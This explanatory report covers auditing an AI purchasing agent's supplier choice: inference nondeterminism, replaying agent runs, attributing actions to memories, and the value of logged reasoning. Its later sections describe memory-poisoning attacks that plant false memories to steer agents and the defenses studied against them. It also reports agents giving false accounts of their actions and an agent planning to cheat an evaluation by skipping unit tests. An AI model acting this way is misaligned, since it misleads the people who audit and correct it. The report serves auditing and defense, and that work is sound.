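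Thinking Machines Lab found that the order of the additions varies mainly because servers process requests in batches of different sizes. Each batch combines requests from several users, and its size depends on how busy the server is. To use the hardware efficiently, the software divides long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of the additions. The auditor's request could therefore lead to slightly different token probabilities at noon and at midnight, even though the other users' text never mixes with it. Many engineers had assumed that the order varies because parallel calculations on a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order, but a server that receives exactly the same set of requests normally gives exactly the same results.

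Most of these differences have no effect. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one ranks as most probable, and the model then continues from a different text. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab used software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

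Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City, so the auditor shouldn't treat 80 different texts as 80 different decisions. The risk of a different decision is greater if the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences in a reasoning model's first tokens can lead to a different chain of reasoning and affect its accuracy. Changing the number or type of GPUs can also change the output. If the purchasing model compared the two quotes in writing at step 3, one different word near the start might lead it to choose supplier A.

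### What inference engines and providers offer

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can now make its outputs repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of a deterministic mode in SGLang, with 50 trials per test. The normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in a test, while the deterministic mode produced the same output every time. Generation in deterministic mode took about 34 per cent longer on average with two of the three software backends tested, and LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists the mode as off by default. The mode also works above temperature 0 if the request includes a seed, a number that fixes the random draws.

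vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a similar mode, which is still in beta, and lists the models and hardware that support it. When Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tested vLLM's first version, none of the small models they tried was repeatable. The current list includes many small models, but a company that depends on the mode should test it on its own machines.

If the server used the normal mode on the day of the order, switching on deterministic mode later will make every rerun give the same output, but not necessarily the original one. If the company had used deterministic mode from the beginning and kept the seed, a rerun would be a strong test of the record, because any difference from the original output would mean that the input, the model, the software or a setting was different.

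The large commercial providers do not promise repeatable outputs. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* marks the seed setting as deprecated and warns that "Determinism is not guaranteed". It refers developers to the system fingerprint, a value that can help them notice changes to OpenAI's servers. According to Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and the fingerprint both match. LangChain, which makes software for connecting to models, describes the seed in Google's service as a "best effort". Anthropic notes that even a temperature of 0 does not make results fully deterministic. One of its newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5, can reject requests that set a temperature.

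Even an exact copy of a request may not give the model the same input. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describe "thinking blocks", pieces of the model's reasoning that the harness sends back with later requests. Blocks from Claude Sonnet 5.5 work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. If another account sends them, the API removes them before the model reads the request and returns no error. An outside auditor who resent the captured request from a separate account would therefore unknowingly test a shorter input. Running the test in the purchasing company's own account avoids this problem. Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if someone edits the system prompt or an earlier message and then sends back a later thinking block. This hinders experiments that alter the input to find causes.

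### Rerunning the agent with its tools

Rerunning the model tests only one step. To test every step that led to the order, including the search for the policy page, the auditor has to rerun the agent from the user's request.

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) sets out a protocol for such tests. The first step is to record everything that stays fixed, including the model, the prompt, the tool definitions, the code that interprets the model's output, the stopping rule and the state of the tools' data. In a live rerun, the tools are called again, so a different outcome may come from the agent or from new data. In a controlled replay, the tools return results from a frozen copy of the data or according to a fixed rule.

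A list of recorded responses is not enough for a controlled replay, because the agent may ask something new. If the purchasing agent asks supplier C for a quote in the rerun but did not do so originally, the record contains no answer. The software could stop the run, return an error or simulate supplier C, and each choice could affect what the agent does next. If the software selected responses only by their position in the list, it might return supplier A's price as C's. Khatchadourian recommends setting a rule for calls that match no recorded response. A frozen copy of the suppliers' catalogues would answer more new questions than a list of old responses, but the company would have had to make one at the time.

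The protocol also requires the investigator to keep every attempt, including errors and retries, and to decide what counts as a repeat. The investigator might count two runs as the same if they lead to the same decision, use the same set of tools, use them in the same order, or pass them the same arguments and get the same results.

To show why this choice matters, Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 runs on two invented tasks. In one, agents decided how to handle alerts about suspicious transactions; in the other, whether to repair a faulty data record, pass it to a person or quarantine it. Claude Sonnet 4 worked through each of 50 data cases three times. It reached the same decision all three times in 84 per cent of the cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26 per cent. In one case, which involved a negative trade price, all three runs ended in quarantine, but only the first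 also called the tool for alerting a person, a difference that comparing only the final decisions would have missed.

An agent can also call the same tools in the same order and reach a different decision. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, repeated its sequence of tools in 92 per cent of the transaction cases and its decision in 86 per cent. In three cases it used the same sequence on every run but did not always reach the same decision. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, repeated both in all 50 transaction cases.

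These percentages depend on the number of runs. If a model gives one answer 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent of the time, the chance that k independent runs all agree is

0.9^k + 0.1^k

This is 73 per cent for three runs and 43 per cent for eight. Khatchadourian ran the commercial models three times per case and the local ones eight times, so their scores are not directly comparable. The models are also old. When the software could not find a decision in the output, it filled in a default label, which may have made some runs look more alike than they were.

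The experiment's logs also wrongly recorded a temperature of 0 for the Anthropic models. The harness had never sent a temperature, so the models had used the provider's default. An auditor who relied on the logs would have repeated the runs with the wrong setting. A capture of the requests would have shown that the setting was missing.

### Retired models, side effects and changed data

A model rerun requires the original model, and commercial models are often available for less than two years. OpenAI's API reference gives 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the August 2025 version of GPT-5, 16 months after the date in its name. Once a model is shut down, OpenAI no longer accepts requests for it through the standard API. OpenAI's *Deprecations* adds that customers will lose their fine-tuned versions of a model when OpenAI deprecates it. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that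 it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, which gave customers two months to finish any reruns.

If the purchasing agent used a model that has since been retired, the auditor could not test that model even with a perfect capture of the request. In Shah's notation, the auditor would still have s_3 but could no longer draw from π. Running the same input through a newer model would only show how the newer model responds, which may be quite different. The company could avoid this problem by rerunning important decisions soon after a complaint and keeping the results, or by using an open-weight model and archiving the weights.

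A model can also change while its name stays the same. Khatchadourian points out that the short names of local models don't identify a fixed set of weights, and one of the names in the experiment ended in "latest". An archived OpenAI guide, *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, says that updates to its servers' numerical configuration "may happen a few times a year". If the company saved the fingerprint with each response, a different fingerprint in the rerun would show the auditor that something had changed, although a matching one would not prove that everything had stayed the same.

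Tools with side effects are a problem for live reruns. The auditor can't let the agent place the order again, so a simulated ordering service has to replace the real one and behave the same way, including any errors that led the agent to choose B. The auditor must also reset the memory store between runs so that what the agent saves in one rerun can't influence the next.

*Proof of Execution* (2026) distinguishes inputs that a program can recompute, inputs that someone captured, and changing inputs that nobody captured. Replay cannot reproduce the third kind. If nobody saved supplier A's quote and A now charges €4,300, a live rerun will probably order from B because B is now cheaper. The result would match the original order, but for a different reason, since B was not cheaper at the time.

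### Twenty reruns of the chair order

Suppose the auditor has the complete request for step 3, the model is still available and the settings are the same. The auditor sends the request 20 times and records the model's output without carrying out the tool calls. A rerun counts as a repeat if the model chooses the same supplier as it did originally, even if the wording differs slightly. In 18 reruns, the model requests an order from supplier B, and in the other two it requests one from A.

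The observed repeat rate p is 18/20, or 90 per cent, but 20 reruns are too few to determine the rate precisely. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate which rates are compatible with such a result:

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of reruns, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With p = 0.9 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 70 to 97 per cent. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 77 to 103 per cent, which includes impossible rates. If 90 of 100 reruns repeated the order, the Wilson interval would narrow to between 83 and 94 per cent.

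The calculation assumes that the reruns are independent draws from the same model. In SGLang's deterministic mode, every request uses seed 42 unless the user sets another. Twenty reruns with that seed would all give the same output and count as only one observation, so the auditor would need a different seed for each run.

The result is good evidence that the model tends to choose B when it receives this input, and that the original order was not a rare accident of sampling. It doesn't show what caused the order, because all 20 runs included the stored preference, the policy page and the earlier delivery date in B's quote. Each of these explanations predicts much the same result, as it did for the logged order, so more reruns of the same input would make the estimate of the rate more precise but wouldn't help choose between them. The model ordered from A twice, so these texts together did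 not guarantee that it would choose B.

If the model had chosen B in only 2 of the 20 reruns, the interval would run from about 3 to 30 per cent. The original order might have been an unlikely result, or the model might have originally received something that the reruns lacked, such as thinking blocks that the API removed or text that survived only in the server's cache. The auditor should rule out missing inputs before attributing the order to chance.

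## How can one tell which document, memory or step caused an action?

To find out whether the preference or the policy page mattered, the auditor can look in the record for signs that the agent used one of them, or rerun the decision with a changed input, for example without the preference.

### Available, delivered, used and decisive

An auditor who says that the preference "was involved" in the order could mean any of four things:

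- The preference was available, meaning that it was in the memory store on the day of the order.
- The harness delivered it, meaning that its text was in a model input.
- The agent used it, meaning that the agent did something that followed from this text and not from another source.
- It made a difference, meaning that an order from supplier B would have been less likely without it.

A memory snapshot can show that the preference was available, and a request capture can show that the harness delivered it. It is harder to establish that the agent used the preference or that the preference affected the order, and neither implies the other. The agent may have followed the preference, and even quoted it, when the policy page would have led to the same order without it. Or the preference may have made B more likely without leaving any visible sign in the agent's output.

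### Judging use from the record

Xu and colleagues built MemUse, a program that judges from the recording of a single run whether an agent used a memory. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A coding agent worked through all 500 problems four times with each of four memory configurations, for a total of the 8,000 runs mentioned earlier. The configurations used three memory systems: Mem0 (in two settings), TencentDB Agent Memory, and MemGovern, which provides a fixed collection of notes on past software repairs.

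Another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, judged each delivered entry. It received the entry's text as the agent had received it, the rest of that model input, and the steps before and after. It rated whether the entry was relevant, accurate and new, whether the agent acted on it, and whether this helped.

The judge may credit an entry only for something specific, such as naming a file that no earlier source mentions and that the agent then opens. It may not credit an entry for advising the agent to run the tests, because coding agents do that anyway. The judge can also credit an entry if the agent names it as its reason, or if the agent drops a recorded plan for the entry's plan immediately after receiving it. The software rejects a verdict if the judge has not opened the necessary steps in full. This prevents the judge from guessing from excerpts, but the judge can still misread the steps it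 opens.

On average, 71.5 to 98.6 per cent of the entries in a delivery were irrelevant, depending on the configuration. The agents also left 51 to 80 per cent of the relevant entries unused. Repetition only partly explains why, since around half or more of these unused entries contained something new to the agent.

The agents acted on only 714 entries. According to the judge, 421 of these helped, 16 did harm and 64 had no effect. The judge could not determine the effect of the other 213 (29.8 per cent), even though it had the whole run and the correct solution to each problem. The agents first acted on about half of the 714 entries at a later step than the one at which they first received them, so an auditor who checks only the next action would miss many uses.

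An entry's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether it helped or harmed. The available evidence contradicted only 3 of the 16 harmful entries. In 10 other cases, following a false entry helped, for instance because testing a wrong repair revealed the real fault.

Counting solved problems was even less informative, because the agents solved between 72.7 and 73.4 per cent with memory and 73.0 per cent without it. In 71 runs, an agent with memory solved a problem that it had failed in all four runs without memory, but the judge found a helpful use of memory in only 6 of those runs. The other 65 successes were probably luck, because runs without memory differed from each other about as much. However, the record would look the same if a memory had influenced the agent without leaving a sign.

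The judge would probably return "undetermined" for the chair order, because both texts favoured B and the order contains nothing specific to either. But if the search query at step 2 already named supplier B, and nothing else in the input had suggested B, the judge could count the query as a use of the preference.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Other researchers ask a model to read the record of a failed run and name the step that caused the failure. They usually test this on the Who&When benchmark, where the best early method was right in only about 14 per cent of cases. *FALAT* (2026) describes the benchmark as 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which people labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step.

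Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write the definition of the decisive step as

i* = min { i : Z(τ̃_i) = 0 }

Here τ̃_i is the run that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly at step i, and Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. The decisive step i* is therefore the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

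The early result of 14 per cent looks worse when compared with random guessing. Liao and colleagues list a random guess at 19.1 per cent on the 126 runs of automatically generated systems, where the three original prompting methods scored between 15.9 and 17.8 per cent. On the 58 runs of a hand-built system, some over 100 steps long, the same methods scored 5 to 7 per cent and a random guess 4.2 per cent.

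Models have since become much better at finding the step. Liao and colleagues' method traces how information passed between steps, looks for loops in which the agents made no progress, and asks a model to choose among at most four candidates. It finds the step in 50.0 per cent of the generated runs and 32.8 per cent of the hand-built ones. But *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that current models did at least as well with a plain prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra found the step in 52.4 per cent of the generated runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3 per cent of the hand-built ones.

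These are the highest scores in either paper, but they are imprecise. They correspond to 33 of 63 runs and 11 of 28 runs, so Zheng and colleagues seem to have tested on about half of the benchmark. The Wilson interval for the second score is 24 to 58 per cent, which is too wide to tell whether the plain prompt beats the more elaborate method.

Zheng and colleagues also found that small models contain more information about the faulty step than their written answers reveal. Qwen 7B's written answers identified the step in at most 14 per cent of the generated runs, while a simple classifier reading the model's internal activations identified it in 48 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because the researchers trained it on labelled runs from the same benchmark and it could learn what labelled steps there tend to look like. The classifier also needs access to the model's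 internals, which a company has only with an open-weight model.

An answer on Who&When is correct if it agrees with human experts, who judged which correction would have saved each run. Nobody reran the runs to check those judgments. A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids this weakness. Its makers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, which produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause (*ReCast*, 2026). However, *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs have several acceptable answers. *BLADE* (2026) removes data left over from the benchmark's construction that would reveal where the error is and that no real investigator would have.

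These methods would not help much with the chair order. They assume that the run failed, but the auditor doesn't yet know whether buying from B was a mistake. They are also used to find which step was responsible, and the auditor already knows that the agent chose the supplier at step 3. The auditor still needs to find out which part of the input led to that choice.

### Redrawing one step

Shah's program, Causal Agent Replay, tests a step by running it again. The user first defines an outcome score between 0 and 1. For the chairs, the score could be 1 for an order from B and 0 for any other result. The program can sample a new action from the model at a step, force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the history, or switch to another model. The agent then continues to the end of the task. The program repeats this many times to estimate how the change affects the outcome.

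Resampling a step changes only the random draw. The program keeps all steps before step k, draws a new action at k from the same model with the same input, and lets the agent continue. If the outcome often changes, the steps before k had not already determined it.

However, if the auditor redraws step 1, the request for quotes, the agent also repeats steps 2 and 3, and at step 3 it chooses supplier A about 10 per cent of the time. Redrawing step 1 therefore appears to change the outcome in those runs, although the request had nothing to do with the choice.

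Shah's solution is the point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Redrawing step 4, the message to the user, cannot change the order, because the agent has already placed it. The rule would therefore select step 3, given enough reruns. If the model chose B 97 per cent of the time at step 3, there would be a 54 per cent chance that every one of 20 reruns chose B (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54). The auditor would then see no effect at step 3 and might wrongly conclude that the agent had committed earlier.

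Shah's rule can also select a different step from the one labelled in Who&When for the same run. Suppose either a neutral search query at step 2 or a better choice at step 3 would have led the agent to order from A. Who&When's definition selects step 2, the earliest step where a change would have corrected the outcome, while Shah's rule selects step 3, the last such step.

Shah tested the rule on a simulated run of three steps in which the middle one determined the outcome. The program found that step, and redrawing the step after it had no significant effect. This is a useful check of the software, but it does not show how well the rule works on real agents, where nobody knows in advance which step caused the outcome.

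### Removing the preference, the policy page or both

To compare the two texts, the auditor has to edit the input. Suppose the auditor takes the captured request for step 3, prepares four versions and reruns each one often enough to know the probability of an order from B almost exactly:

| Version of the input | Probability of an order from B |
|---|---|
| Preference and policy page | 0.90 |
| Policy page only | 0.85 |
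| Preference only | 0.80 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

The simplest method is leave-one-out, which means removing one text at a time and comparing the result with the full input:

Preference: 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05

Policy page: 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10

The two effects add up to only 0.15, yet removing both texts lowers the probability by 0.80. If the auditor removes only the preference or only the page, the remaining text still leads the agent to B.

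Leave-one-out correctly estimates the effect of removing one text while keeping the other. If the company deleted the preference and left the page alone, it could expect about 85 of every 100 such orders to go to B, down from 90. But these small effects don't show that the two texts hardly mattered.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the whole effect between the texts. It starts with neither text and adds them one after the other, in every possible order, and then averages how much each text raised the probability when it was added. Let v(S) be the probability of an order from B when the input contains the texts in S. For two texts, i and j, the value of i is

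φ_i = ½ [v({i}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({i, j}) − v({j})]

For the chair order, this gives:

Preference: ½ (0.80 − 0.10) + ½ (0.90 − 0.85) = 0.375

Policy page: ½ (0.85 − 0.10) + ½ (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.425

The values add up to 0.80, the effect of both texts together, and show that both contributed a lot, the page slightly more. But they don't predict the result of any change the company could make. Removing the preference lowers the probability by 0.05 if the page stays and by 0.70 if the page has already been removed, but never by 0.375, the preference's value. Weighting each order of adding the texts equally is a convention for dividing credit fairly, and the agent did not receive the texts in both orders.

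So the auditor cannot report the page as "the reason" just because its value is higher. The order didn't depend on the page alone, since the preference would usually have led to the same supplier. A probability also doesn't explain one particular order. Suppose that 90 of 100 draws at step 3 go to B with both texts, and 85 would without the preference. Then at least 5 of the 90 orders depended on the preference, and at most 15 did, because only 15 orders would go to A without it. The chance that this order depended on the preference is therefore between 5/90 and 15/90, or about 6 to 17 per cent. The chance that it depended on the page is 11 to 22 per cent, and the chance that it depended on having at least one of the two texts is 89 to 100 per cent.

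More reruns would not narrow these ranges. To narrow them, the auditor would have to repeat the original random draw with a different input, and Shah points out that it is hard to keep the randomness the same once the texts diverge. The safest statement is therefore that the agent would very probably not have ordered from B if both texts had been missing.

The division also depends on which inputs the auditor tests. B's earlier delivery date stayed in all four versions and may explain the remaining 10 per cent. If the auditor also ran versions without it, the date would have its own Shapley value, and the values for the preference and the page could change.

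### Reruns and their cost

The auditor would not know the four probabilities in advance. In 20 reruns of each version, the agent would on average order from B 18 times with both texts and 17 times without the preference. That difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the 5 per cent significance level, the auditor would need around 680 reruns of each version. Detecting the effect of the page would take about 200. The joint effect is much easier to detect, because 20 reruns with neither text would produce about 2 orders from B instead of 18. An auditor who can make only a few reruns should therefore remove all suspected texts together before testing them individually.

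Leave-one-out needs the original plus one version per text, or 11 versions for ten texts. An exact Shapley calculation needs a version for every combination of texts, so the number doubles with each added text and reaches 1,024 for ten. Shah's program instead samples random orders in which to add the steps and stops at a fixed budget, which introduces some sampling error.

Shah tested this estimate on a simulated run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. Each step has a 0.3 chance of going wrong when redrawn. Redrawing both lowers the chance of failure from 1 to 0.3² = 0.09, so their total effect is 0.91. Redrawing only one lowers it to 0.3, so leave-one-out testing would credit each step with 0.7, or 1.4 together. It overcounts here because the failure requires both steps, whereas it undercounts in the chair order because either text is enough. The program estimated Shapley values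 of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for a third that had no influence. These summed to 0.909, close to the correct total of 0.91.

### Memories that back each other up

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, use leave-one-out to find harmful entries in a memory store after an agent has already misbehaved. They define the influence of a memory m as

h(original output) − h(output without m)

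where h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. The software deletes one memory, reruns the agent, and puts the memory back before it tests the next. This takes one rerun for each retrieved memory in each harmful event. A second score measures how far each memory contradicts others on similar subjects. The software adds the two scores with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and removes the memories with the highest totals.

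The researchers tested this on an attack in which someone plants false memories through ordinary conversations with the agent. In one task, the false memories made the agent give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions containing the word "food". In the other, the false memories made a shopping agent buy a particular brand when the user asked for a toothbrush.

| Task and model | Attacks that succeeded before | After removal, influence score only | After removal, both scores |
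|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 32.0% | 0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 34.0% | 0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0% | 28.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 48.3% | 0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0% | 46.1% | 0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0% | 45.6% | 0% |

Deleting the same number of memories at random had little effect, so the scores do identify relevant entries. But the zero success rates look fragile, because between 19 and 40 per cent of the attacks still succeeded when the influence score had a weight of 0.4 or 0.8. The paper's results for DeepSeek on the questions are also inconsistent, with one table giving 10 per cent and another giving 0 at the same share of false memories. The test measures how many attacks still succeed after the deletions, not whether the method correctly identifies the memory behind each harmful output.

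The method failed once the store contained too many false memories. On the questions, it stopped every attack when 10 per cent of the entries were false, but at 25 per cent, between 40 and 70 per cent of attacks still succeeded. On the shopping task, 80 per cent or more succeeded when 24 per cent of the entries were false. Tan and colleagues suggest that the false memories then support one another, so removing one changes little. The preference and the policy page support each other in the same way. If the agent retrieves two memories with the same false rule, and either alone is enough to mislead it, both can receive an influence score of zero.

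A single rerun per memory is also a weak test when the model's choices vary. In the chair example, the agent would choose B with probability 0.85 in a rerun without the preference and 0.80 in a rerun without the page. The chance that it would choose B in both is therefore 68 per cent (0.85 × 0.80), and the auditor would then wrongly conclude that neither text affected the choice.

### Predicting the effect of a memory

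*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses reruns to train a model to predict a memory's influence without further reruns. For each action, the method reruns the agent from its state just before the action, first with its original memories and then with one memory rewritten to remove the suspected harmful instruction but keep the harmless facts. It records whether the rewrite changed the next action, stopped an attack, prevented a rule violation, or allowed the agent to complete its task.

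The method repeats each comparison three times and takes the majority result for each of these four effects. An action with four retrieved memories therefore requires 15 continuations, three with the original memories and twelve with one memory rewritten. Each continuation can include many model and tool calls.

The trained model reads only what was available before the action. Pan and colleagues tested it on three sets of attacks on agents' memories. The hardest was MPBench, where about 4 per cent of the memories were influential when GPT-5.6 Luna ran the agent. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the other memories, the trained model flagged 55 per cent of the influential ones. Claude Opus 5, given a few examples in its prompt, flagged 40 per cent.

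Among 1,000 memories, the trained model would flag about 23 of the 41 influential ones and 96 others, so about four in five flags would be false. A prediction alone would therefore be poor evidence that a particular memory caused a particular action. Predictions may still be useful for choosing which memories to test, because direct reruns took roughly 20 times as long as predictions. An investigator with hundreds of candidates could rerun the decision only for the flagged memories.

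The model did better as a defence. When Pan and colleagues had a language model rewrite the flagged memories before the agent read them, the success rate of memories with open hijacking instructions fell from 46.7 to 5.3 per cent on one benchmark. This defence added about 1.5 seconds to each task.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that changing one memory at a time misses interactions between memories, so the method shares MemAudit's problem with overlapping causes. It is also designed for harmful instructions. A language model asked to remove a suspected attack might leave "Prefers supplier B for furniture" unchanged because it doesn't look suspicious. For the chair order, the auditor would have to write a replacement, such as "The company buys furniture from several suppliers", and report it. Replacing the memory with a blank space, with this sentence or with a preference for supplier A would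 test a different change each time.

### Which records each test needs

The auditor can run several of these tests with request captures alone, but any test that repeats the memory search also requires the memory store as it was at the time of the original search.

| Test | Are request captures enough? | Is the old memory store necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether the preference reached the model | Yes, if the memory text is identifiable | No |
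| Judge from the record whether the agent used it | Yes, with captures of all steps and the tool results | Only to trace where the entry came from |
| Edit the input of step 3 and redraw the choice | Yes, if the original model is still available | No |
| Rerun all steps without the preference | No, the tools and their data are needed too | Yes, if the agent searches its memory again |
| Delete the preference from the store and repeat the search | No | Yes, with the original index, query and ranking rules |
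| Test an entry that the search missed | Only if the entry's wording survives elsewhere | Yes, otherwise |

Removing a text from a captured request and deleting it from the store can give different results. MemAudit removes the text from the request when the log identifies the retrieved memories, as in the question task, and deletes it from the store when the log does not, as in the shopping task. If the auditor deletes the preference from the store and repeats the search, another entry may take its place. If that entry is "The company prefers supplier B", the agent will probably still order from B, but it might instead be the finance department's instruction to take the cheapest offer. Editing the captured request tests what the text contributed to the past order, while deleting the entry from the store tests whether the deletion would prevent similar orders.

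Editing only step 3 can also underestimate the preference's effect. Suppose the model read the preference at step 1 and therefore searched for "supplier B furniture contract" at step 2, which found the policy page. If the auditor removes the preference only from the input of step 3, that input still contains the query and the page, though both might have been absent if the model had never read the preference. This test therefore measures only the direct effect on step 3. To measure the total effect, the auditor would have to remove the preference at step 1 and let the agent write and run a new query, which requires the policy pages and the search index from that day.

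A company can also collect causal evidence in advance. Xu and colleagues' Causal Memory Policy randomly varies the memories a model receives and records the probabilities. If the purchasing company had withheld the preference from a random tenth of its furniture orders, it could now compare the two groups without an old snapshot or a retired model. It would learn the preference's average effect on such orders, but not whether this order depended on it. With only a few furniture orders a year, it would also wait a long time for an answer.

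## Does the agent's own stated reasoning explain its action?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. Engineers call this the chain of thought, and providers often call it thinking. If the purchasing company kept the reasoning for step 3, the auditor could check whether it mentions the stored preference or the policy page. The auditor could also ask the agent today why it chose supplier B. The answer might sound as convincing, but the model would be writing it months after the order.

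### Reasoning before the action and explanations afterwards

In Shah's notation, a reasoning model writes the reasoning r_k first and then the action, which can depend on it:

r_k ~ π(· | s_k)

a_k ~ π(· | s_k, r_k)

An explanation e that the auditor requests later is a new output:

e ~ π′(· | s′, q)

Here q is the auditor's question, s′ is the context and memory the harness supplies when the auditor asks it, and π′ is the model in use at that time. In the chair example, s′ might contain the order, the rewritten policy page and the merged entry "The company prefers supplier B". The model could then justify the order with wording that did not exist when the agent placed the order.

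Asking immediately after the order, in the same session, is better because s′ still contains most of s_3, though it may not contain the reasoning. By default, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models receive their reasoning from earlier turns, but its older models do not. A turn covers all the work on one user message. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* describes a similar change. Claude Opus models since 4.5 and Sonnet models since 4.6 keep the reasoning from all earlier turns, while older ones keep only that of the current turn. If the user of an older model asks "why?" in the next message, the model has to infer its reasons from the visible history, much as an auditor would.

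Switching models can also remove the reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cannot read the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's API drops earlier reasoning when a request comes from another organisation or goes to another model family. Since GPT-6.2, it also does so when someone has edited the preceding history. A field in the response gives the reason for the removal, so an auditor can check whether the model still had its old reasoning when it wrote the explanation. Asking the model to repeat that reasoning may not work, because several of Anthropic's newer models can refuse such requests.

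An explanation requested after the action can give the auditor a lead. If the agent mentions a preference for supplier B, the auditor can search the request capture for that preference. But the explanation is not a record of the decision, and agents in real incidents have given false accounts of their own actions.

### What a company can log

The company can log the full reasoning only if the provider returns it. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models return a summary. OpenAI's hosted models don't return the full text either, and Google's *Gemini thinking* likewise describes optional summaries and encrypted data. A company that runs an open-weight model itself can log the full reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how operators of gpt-oss, its open-weight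 model, can return the raw reasoning with each response.

| Model | Full reasoning text | Readable summary | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, through Anthropic's API | No | Yes, but newer models omit it by default | Yes |
| OpenAI's hosted models | No | On request, if the model supports it | Yes, if OpenAI does not store the response itself |
| Gemini 2.5 and 3 | No | On request, but sometimes empty | Yes |
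| gpt-oss on the company's own servers | Yes | Not needed | Not needed |

With default settings, a request capture from Claude Opus 5.5 would contain an empty reasoning field and a long encrypted string. The auditor might learn from the token counts that the model had reasoned at length before ordering from B, but could not read the reasoning. The company should still save the string because rerunning a later step requires it. Anthropic's server decrypts the string when the harness sends it back.

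A summary of the reasoning is easier to use but is another step removed from the decision. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and the model that acts never sees it. Anthropic states that the summary preserves the key ideas, but if the summary mentions only the policy page, the auditor cannot tell whether the original reasoning also mentioned the preference.

Some newer Claude models also write short progress notes for the user between tool calls. In the setting that returns summaries, Anthropic gives these notes the same format as the summarised reasoning and does not label them. A passage such as "Supplier B matches company policy, placing the order" could therefore be a summary of either the model's reasoning or a note it wrote for the user.

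A model may have reasoned before acting even if its reasoning summary is empty. Google lists several causes of empty summaries, including a request too simple to need much reasoning and a setting that turns summaries off. Software faults can also cause them. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, someone apparently on OpenAI's staff said that summaries went missing more often in long conversations and when the model made tool calls before its final answer. Both are common when agents run. The same person said that OpenAI had reversed the change responsible, but some users still reported the problem.

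An outside auditor may therefore need help from the provider as well as the purchasing company, because the provider can use text that its customer never sees. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it added automatic monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of the model with tools, and Gizmodo quotes the company as saying that this includes the chain of thought. But an auditor cannot assume that the provider kept the reasoning from a particular chair order or would hand it over.

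### What reasoning can add to the record

*The Reasoning Revolution* (Seifried, 2025), an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, gives the most optimistic account of such logs. Someone asked Seifried why he had created an entry in Airtable, an online database, two months earlier, and he couldn't remember doing it. Airtable's audit log showed that the entry was created with an access token he had set up for AI tools, so he searched his saved conversations with Claude and found the request.

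Seifried had asked Claude to add two links to one database and create a project in another, "CINO Research". Claude put the project in "Research Initiative Tracker" instead. According to its saved reasoning, that database seemed more appropriate because it had tables such as "Initiatives" and "Proposals". Seifried concludes that logs can now show why something happened, and that 15 minutes of reading can replace hours of reconstruction.

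The saved conversation clearly helped, but most of the findings did not depend on the agent's reasoning. The audit log identified the system, the user's message showed what he had asked for, and the tool calls could show which database the agent had changed. The reasoning added the agent's stated reason for choosing that database. That record is much better evidence than Seifried's memory after two months, and the table names are a plausible reason. But nobody tested whether the names made the difference, for example by renaming the tables and rerunning the request. Perhaps the agent had failed to find "CINO Research" and would have used any database with a similar name.

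An agent's reasoning can also reveal a plan that its actions do not. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an OpenAI evaluation in which an agent's chain of thought included a plan to cheat by skipping unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works. In the tool log, a skipped test might look like an oversight, but the reasoning showed that the agent was trying to pass the evaluation without doing the work.

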